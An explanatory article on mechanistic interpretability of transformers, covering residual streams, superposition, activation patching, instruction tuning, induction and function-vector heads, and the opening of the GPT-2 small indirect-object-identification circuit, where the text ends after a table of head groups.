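# Transformer circuits in instruction-tuned language models

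## Transformers, circuits and instruction tuning: the basic terms

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. A transformer circuit is a set of parts inside such a network, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling which city a building stands in. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

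The circuits idea came from earlier work on vision models, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal Distill. For example, they traced how an image classifier combines detectors for wheels and windows into a car detector.

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The language models that the public uses have gone through it, but much of the early work on circuits used models that had not. How far the early findings apply to instruction-tuned models depends on what the tuning does to circuits.

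### One prompt through the network

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position.

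The rest of the model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary neural network). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of these blocks. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus every output so far. A later layer can erase an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative.

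An attention layer has many attention heads running in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. Its QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit determines what information the head moves. For the Colosseum prompt, some heads have to carry information about the building forward to "of", because the model predicts the next word from the state at that last position.

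An MLP layer processes each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe these neurons as pattern detectors. The better the incoming vector matches a neuron's input weights, the more of its fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns these scores into probabilities, and "Rome" should have the highest. The selected token is added to the text, and the model runs the stack again to produce the next one.

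The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with a term from each head and each MLP layer. This lets us measure how much each part contributes, although a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the arithmetic a little. A component is any part we treat as one unit in an explanation, which may be a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature. A circuit is a set of components plus the connections between them that matter for the behaviour being explained.

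*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of a two-component circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, and researchers rarely claim to have found the smallest set of components that can perform the task.

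### Features and superposition

Unlike the neuron in the Nobel example, neurons in real networks often don't respond to just one recognisable thing. Olah and colleagues describe one in their image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found that the classifier has a clean car detector in one layer but spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Circuit work therefore needs a unit other than the neuron, and the usual choice is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that is active for a recognisable concept. A single neuron is the special case where the direction lines up with one coordinate.

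A network can store more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store three features there by pointing them 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a set of active features by adding their vectors. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

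| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers one active feature perfectly and two at half strength, but three cancel out. How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about one in twenty inputs with any active feature has more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with little loss of accuracy.

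This is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this through ordinary training. When they trained a network with two dimensions on five features that were nearly always active, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that once the represented features outnumber the dimensions, their vectors have to overlap.

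These are toy networks, and the 2022 paper states that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. But space in a real model is clearly limited. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the residual stream, and all of those neurons write to it. Inspecting the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore close to useless, so researchers train additional sparse networks, such as transcoders, to separate the features.

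### Why intervene

Some methods let researchers examine a model's activations with little compute and without changing them. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activations, as if that layer were the last. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. Both methods can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it.

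In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave base models and their tuned versions true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes distinguished true from false statements with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Inferring a truth-telling circuit from the probe results would therefore have been wrong for those models.

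To claim that a component belongs to a circuit, researchers have to change the component and see how the model's output changes. Ablation does this crudely, by setting the component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation removes all the information the component carried. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact about a place, and that the building is the Colosseum. If the model no longer answers correctly after ablation, the loss of any of these could be the reason.

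Activation patching is more selective. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at one position, replaced by its saved value. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for each activation of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any shift comes from that difference. Using activations saved from an Italian prompt about the Colosseum would test the effect of language instead.

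Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool for this kind of patching. In their example, moving just the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first for that state and "Paris" only third. Patching shows what the later layers do with the state, while the lens gives a hint of what it holds.

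Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient. In the Nobel example, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, but only restoring the neuron repairs it, so an experimenter who tried restoration alone would miss the head. Corruption alone can also mislead, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, which makes the original head look far less important than it is.

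Patching also gives no evidence about prompts the experimenter didn't try. Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream, while path patching confines it to one connection.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may keep writing after it has answered a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

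Developers turn a pretrained model into an instruction-tuned one in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example dialogues. It still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss. The weight updates are small. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate was thirty times lower in this stage than in pretraining.

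Developers next train the model on preferences, using pairs of replies in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model that gives each reply a score r, so that the probability of preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning in which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, a fixed rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. This suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

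*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model from the same institute, publicly documents all of these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows its recipe without the final reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and then 150,000 preference pairs.

All of this training data goes through a chat template, the fixed pattern of tokens that tells the model whose turn it is. Suppose the developer's instruction is "Answer briefly" and the user asks "Which city is the Colosseum in?" In one common format, which Lambert prints in full, the model receives a single run of tokens:

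- a token for the start of the text;
- a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", a line break, "Answer briefly", and a marker that closes the turn;
- the opening marker again, the word "user", a line break, the question, and the closing marker;
- the opening marker once more, the word "assistant", a line break, and nothing after it.

The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker. The network processes these markers like any other tokens, and each has its own position in the residual stream. They sit between the user's last word and the first word of the reply, so any information the model has computed about the question must reach the last marker before it can affect the answer. Laubrock surveys several comparisons of base and chat models in which much of what tuning adds appears at these tokens.

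### What tuning can and cannot change

Instruction tuning can change every weight in the network, including those in the embedding, the matrices inside each attention head, the MLP layers and the unembedding, though some methods that use fewer resources train only a small share of the weights. It does not change the architecture. The tuned model has the same number of layers and heads as its base model and the same residual stream width. Its layers still add their output to the residual stream, and each position still cannot use information from later positions.

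Each head in the tuned model has a counterpart in the base model with the same position and shape, so researchers can compare the two directly and patch activations from one into the other. Laubrock did so with another judgment, whether a human or an AI wrote a given German text. Tuning made the answers worse on average, although probes showed that the models still represented the difference between human and AI text. In the two models with published checkpoints from each stage, the change arose during supervised fine-tuning and came from weights in the early layers. From the middle layers on, the states at the positions after the text carried this change, and the states of the text itself no longer did.

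Instruction tuning could build new circuits, reweight old ones, or rewire old components, and each would leave different traces. A new circuit would contain components that matter in the tuned model but whose counterparts in the base model do nothing similar. Reweighting would keep the same components and connections but make their effects larger or smaller. Rewiring would keep the components but change which of them feed which, and an experimenter who only ablates components one at a time could easily mistake it for reweighting. A single round of training could do some of each.

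The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it a format. That would favour reweighting. Laubrock finds his results largely consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text goes, but a change that starts in the early layers affects more than the surface of the output. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Reinforcement learning can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests, and developers spend a growing share of their computing power on it. In his view, the idea that tuning only draws out what is already there will probably hold only for light tuning. If he is right, circuits from a small model tuned on a few thousand example dialogues may be a poor guide to an assistant that has had weeks of reinforcement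 learning.

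## Attention-only transformers with one and two layers

The neurons in MLP layers are nonlinear, so we can't multiply out the weights of a model that has them into one readable formula. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out and trained attention-only transformers with zero, one or two layers. The models typically had 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head, which makes a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They were base models, and very weak even for 2021. But their weights show exactly how each token in the prompt affects each logit, and researchers still use the concepts developed on them to study much larger models.

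### Virtual weights

Every layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. The stream itself only sums what the layers write. So if an early layer writes with the matrix W_out and a later layer reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the effective connection between them, even with forty layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. If a product is close to zero, almost nothing that the early layer writes reaches the later one directly. If instruction tuning changed one layer's output matrix, that layer's virtual weights to every later layer would change too, so even a small update could slightly shift many connections.

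The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated every vector in it, and rotated the matrices that read from it or write to it to match, the model would give the same output. We therefore have no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself, and directions and subspaces matter instead. A head with 64 dimensions uses only a small part of the stream, so two heads can easily write to parts that don't overlap.

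Even so, the residual stream has limited space. The first half of a 50-layer model has a hundred neurons for each dimension of the stream, and the second half has about as many. Signals from the first half can reach the second only through the stream, so they have to share it in superposition. Some components may also clear space. For example, certain MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they may delete the information that activates them.

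### The QK and OV circuits of a head

Let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j. Textbooks describe the output of a head in three steps. The head computes a value vector W_V x_j at each position, adds the values up using attention weights A_ij to get a result for position i, and multiplies that result by an output matrix W_O. With the attention weights given, every step is linear, so the three collapse into one:

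output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Standard code concatenates the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large matrix, which makes the heads look dependent on each other. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result. Each head then has its own output matrix, W_O, and adds its output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer.

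The head computes its attention weights using two more matrices, W_Q and W_K. It computes a query W_Q x_i at the position i that receives information and a key W_K x_j at each position j that could supply it. The attention score is their dot product, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. Softmax, which also turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into weights that sum to one over position i and all earlier positions.

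The four matrices therefore act only in two pairs, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K in the QK circuit and W_OV = W_O W_V in the OV circuit. In the models above, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, so storing it as two thin matrices saves a lot of computation. To understand a head, Elhage and colleagues prefer to use the products, since individual queries, keys and values have no meaning apart from them.

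### Path expansion

A model with no layers embeds the current token and then unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is the token's one-hot vector, W_E is the embedding and W_U is the unembedding. The model can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can learn is bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Every larger transformer contains the same term, because the residual stream gives the embedding a direct path to the unembedding. This term often covers word pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

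Adding one layer of attention and multiplying everything out gives:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The output of a one-layer model with 12 heads is a sum of 13 paths, one direct and one through each head. Elhage and colleagues call this decomposition path expansion. Each path begins and ends at tokens, so we can write its effects as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A head's full OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of each possible output token. Its full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives how strongly each token attends to each earlier token.

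The formula isn't quite linear, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. To get around this, the experimenter runs the model once and saves all its attention patterns, then runs it again with the patterns frozen at the saved values. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so we can attribute them exactly. This doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, which requires a separate analysis of the QK circuit.

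### Skip-trigrams and copying

In a one-layer model, each head connects an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", for example, any number of words can fill the gap. A one-layer attention-only model is equivalent to a bigram table plus a large collection of skip-trigrams. Some look strange because of how the tokenizer splits words. "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. A name like "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

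The split into two circuits also causes errors. The QK circuit depends on the source and current tokens, and the OV circuit depends on the source and next tokens, so nothing in the head depends on all three. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 3 each. The head then raises both logits by 1.8 after either "in" or "at". "Keep in bay" and "keep at mind" get the same boost as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and other parts of the model have to compensate. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, although they did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

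Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy. Attending to a token raises that token's logit, and the QK circuit limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. The researchers used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of matrix entries. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue in an OV circuit means that some combination of tokens, perhaps all plural nouns, raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers found by inspecting the weights by hand.

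The test is good evidence but not a proof. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the first token still lowers its own logit by 1.

Whether this counts as understanding the model depends on the standard. The algorithm is fully known, but it is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV circuit of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their position to having the weights of a giant linear regression.

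### Composition between two layers

In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, path expansion gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. The second-layer heads also read the first layer's output from the residual stream, and that output can affect their queries, keys and values.

In query composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head through W_Q, so information moved to the current position affects where the later head attends. In key composition, the output enters through W_K, so information moved to earlier positions affects whether the later head attends to them. In value composition, it enters through W_V, and the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved. Two heads linked by value composition behave like an additional "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of their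 two patterns. If one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, the pair can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

Elhage and colleagues measure composition with a ratio of matrix norms. For key composition between a first-layer head h₁ and a second-layer head h₂, it is

‖W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁)‖ / (‖W_QK(h₂)‖ ‖W_OV(h₁)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of W_QK(h₂), and value composition uses W_OV(h₂) in its place. The ratio is zero when the second head reads nothing that the first head writes. Random matrices overlap a little by chance, so the researchers subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

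The original figure for a two-layer model showed only key composition, between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. It now carries a correction, because the software had multiplied the matrices in a different order, which changes norms but not eigenvalues. The corrected figure still shows the key composition, along with some composition that the first version missed. Two of the second-layer heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is more complicated than the usual account of it.

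The same ratio could help distinguish rewiring from reweighting in a tuned model. If the ratio rises for a pair of heads that barely interacted in the base model, tuning has connected them. In a transformer with MLP layers, the ratio would not measure connections that run through those layers.

### An induction head on five tokens

The second-layer heads in that figure are induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. A token's embedding does not record which token came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the token to copy and the second occurrence of its predecessor therefore share no information at the start, so the circuit needs two layers.

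Suppose a made-up model processes the sequence "Hugh Pike met Hugh", preceded by a special start token. Its residual stream has two halves with three dimensions each. The embedding writes a token's identity into the first half as (1, 0, 0) for "Hugh", (0, 1, 0) for "Pike" and (0, 0, 1) for "met". The second half starts at zero. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity into the second half of the current position.

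The induction head in the second layer takes its query from the first half of the stream and its keys from the second half. Each token's score is 8 times the dot product of the query and that token's key, except that the start token always scores 4. At the last position, the query is (1, 0, 0), which represents "Hugh".

| Position | Token | First half: own token | Second half: previous token | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
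|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Hugh | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Pike | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.981 |
| 3 | met | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.000 |
| 4 | Hugh | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.000 |

Only "Pike" has a key that matches the query, because only "Pike" came after "Hugh". The OV circuit reads the first half at the attended position and multiplies it by 5. That adds 0.981 × 5 = 4.9 to the logit of "Pike" and almost nothing to the others. If no other component contributes, "Pike" then has a probability of over 98% among these three words.

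At position 3, the head has nothing to copy because "met" hasn't appeared earlier. It puts 95% of its attention on the start token and writes almost nothing. Induction heads in trained models also attend to the first token when they have no match.

Ablating the previous-token head in the first layer empties the second half at every position. The start token then receives 93% of the attention from position 4, and the logit of "Pike" rises by less than 0.1. The previous-token head is therefore essential, even though it adds nothing directly to that logit. Someone looking only at attention patterns would see the induction head attend to "Pike" and could easily overlook the previous-token head that makes this possible.

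The previous-token head adds t_iᵀ W t_{j−1} to the attention score between positions i and j, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁) W_E. For the circuit to work, W has to match tokens with themselves, and the induction head's OV circuit has to copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both conditions with eigenvalues and found that all the induction heads in their model were at the strongly positive extreme on both. They had first noticed these heads because the heads had large key composition, but the test was not circular, because a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues.

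### Two further tests of the two-layer model

In another test, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow others don't help predict such a sequence. The induction heads still attended from each repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence, so they must apply a general rule rather than a memorised table of phrases.

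This test has since become a standard score. With N tokens followed by a copy of the same N tokens, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a head's induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a_{i,j} is the attention weight from position i to position j. A head that always attends fully to the right token scores 1.

Value composition remained a concern because the 144 virtual heads, though each looked weak, might have mattered together. Ablation normally removes a component's whole output, but the researchers wanted to remove only paths of a certain length. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns frozen, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss (the penalty for poor predictions) in this second run reflects the direct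 path alone. In the third run, they added the outputs saved in the second. The heads had computed those outputs from the bare embeddings, so the logits now included paths through one head but not through two. Each further run includes paths through one more head, and the drop in loss measures what those paths contribute.

Paths through two heads contributed little, and most of what attention added came from individual second-layer heads. This result is compatible with the induction circuit, which depends on key composition, because freezing the attention patterns keeps query and key composition intact.

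### MLP layers and other omissions

Elhage and colleagues ignored biases and layer normalisation and left MLP layers out of the models. Ignoring biases is harmless, since one can represent them as weights on an extra dimension that always equals one. Most of layer normalisation also folds into the neighbouring matrices, except for a division by a number that depends on the current vector. This division rescales every path through that layer, so comparing paths that pass through different layers is unreliable.

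The serious omission in attention-only models is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with these layers, so studying attention alone explains less than the remaining third of the parameters.

Even simple copying may depend on MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for the best heads in eight small open models, against about 0.011 expected by chance. Ablating the top induction head reduced in-context copying, but ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by a comparable amount or more. In Pythia-70M, the smallest of a family of open research models, the drops were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP. An entire MLP layer is much larger than one head, so the comparison slightly favors the MLP. Still, the ablations suggest that ordinary models need MLPs for copying,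 which the attention-only account does not predict.

### Induction heads in models up to 13 billion parameters

Induction heads drew attention because they seemed to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with MLP layers, they could no longer derive a head's function from its weights, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

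The measure of in-context learning was the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, this gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. Neither change happened in the one-layer model.

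The changes in individual predictions look like induction specifically, whereas the timing alone could mean that models learn to compose heads in general at that point and induction is only one result. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The new error is stronger evidence of induction than the improvement, since many mechanisms could help with repeated names but few would cause this mistake.

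Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key of every token with the key of the token before it, in a proportion σ(α) that it learns:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

This change does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They ran no ablations on the large models and describe their evidence there as correlational. They had also saved only about 15 snapshots of those models during training.

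For the large models, the researchers offered examples instead. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copies random sequences and also helps translate. Within a French or German version of a sentence, it attends to the English word whose translation should come next. Another head handles lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads seem to match meaning rather than exact tokens. The same circuit could do this if its keys and queries carried abstract features from earlier layers, but the researchers could not trace that in the weights.

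The behavioural definition also covers more than one circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, which relies on query composition. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. A base model and its tuned version could therefore have equal induction scores but run different circuits.

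After the early jump, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th token was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The similar gap remained puzzling because large models are far better at picking up a new task from a prompt. This suggests that the gap misses much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

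### Their share of in-context learning

In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a handful of solved examples, such as words and their plurals, and the model has to solve a new case. Function-vector heads are another possible explanation for this ability, besides induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified these heads, whose outputs carry a compact code for the task. Adding that code to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. In GPT-J, an open model, some of these heads were also induction heads. Others attended in the same way on few-shot prompts but showed no induction on random tokens.

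In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts and replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. A head scores highly if this restores the correct answer. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

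That correlation strongly affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated either the top induction heads or the top function-vector heads, accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks fell, and it fell more for function-vector heads. They then ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Earlier studies had probably credited induction with effects that came from heads of both kinds.

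The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the loss gap between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this gap more than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. So the 2022 findings may well hold for the loss gap, but they don't carry over to few-shot learning in larger models. The newer ablation spares every head that scores highly as both an induction head and a function-vector head, so it can't rule out that those heads use induction for part of their work.

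Models still need induction heads for tasks that consist of repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Ablating the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and left a 3-billion-parameter model only somewhat above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating more than three of the top induction heads was enough to stop a model from recognizing its target patterns.

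Ordinary text also contains a lot of repetition. To study models with less pressure to copy, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) marked every token in a training set that a model could predict correctly by copying what followed an earlier match. These made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens. Since copying helps predict so many tokens, it is unsurprising that models learn induction early. Models also seem to form fewer induction heads when they need them less. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in models with a built-in copying mechanism.

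The way a model gets its depth also affects how much it relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that gain layers during training by duplicating existing ones, and models that run the same block of layers several times. Ablating induction heads hurt few-shot performance and late-token prediction more in both kinds of model than in a conventional model of the same depth. The share of in-context learning that induction heads provide therefore probably varies between models.

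Part of the disagreement may come from treating induction as one thing. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Models use the concept-level heads to translate words and the token-level heads to copy nonsense verbatim. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two routes operate independently. That is hard to reconcile with the translation head from 2022, which also copied random tokens, unless some heads belong to both routes.

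Heads can also change their function during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked seven Pythia models across training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps heads develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Ablating function-vector heads that show no induction behaviour clearly hurts performance, which counts against the alternative explanation that the heads simply do both jobs. Because a head's position in the network does not settle its function, researchers comparing base and tuned models have to test the head again after tuning.

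## Choosing the right name in a sentence: a circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a base model from 2019 with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 117 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so researchers call this task indirect object identification.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Their circuit became the standard example in the field, and researchers still test newer methods on the same task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

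Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name beat the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but this is an easy standard because it leaves out every other possible next word. The average probability of the right name was only 49%.

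### Seven groups of heads

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit does roughly this. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | identity of the previous token | induction heads |
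| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | position of the first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | position of the first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | which name and position to avoid | name movers |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" | unembedding |
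| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | a vector that lowers the logit of "Mary" | unembedding |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies by head | mostly names, with little effect while the name movers work | unembedding |

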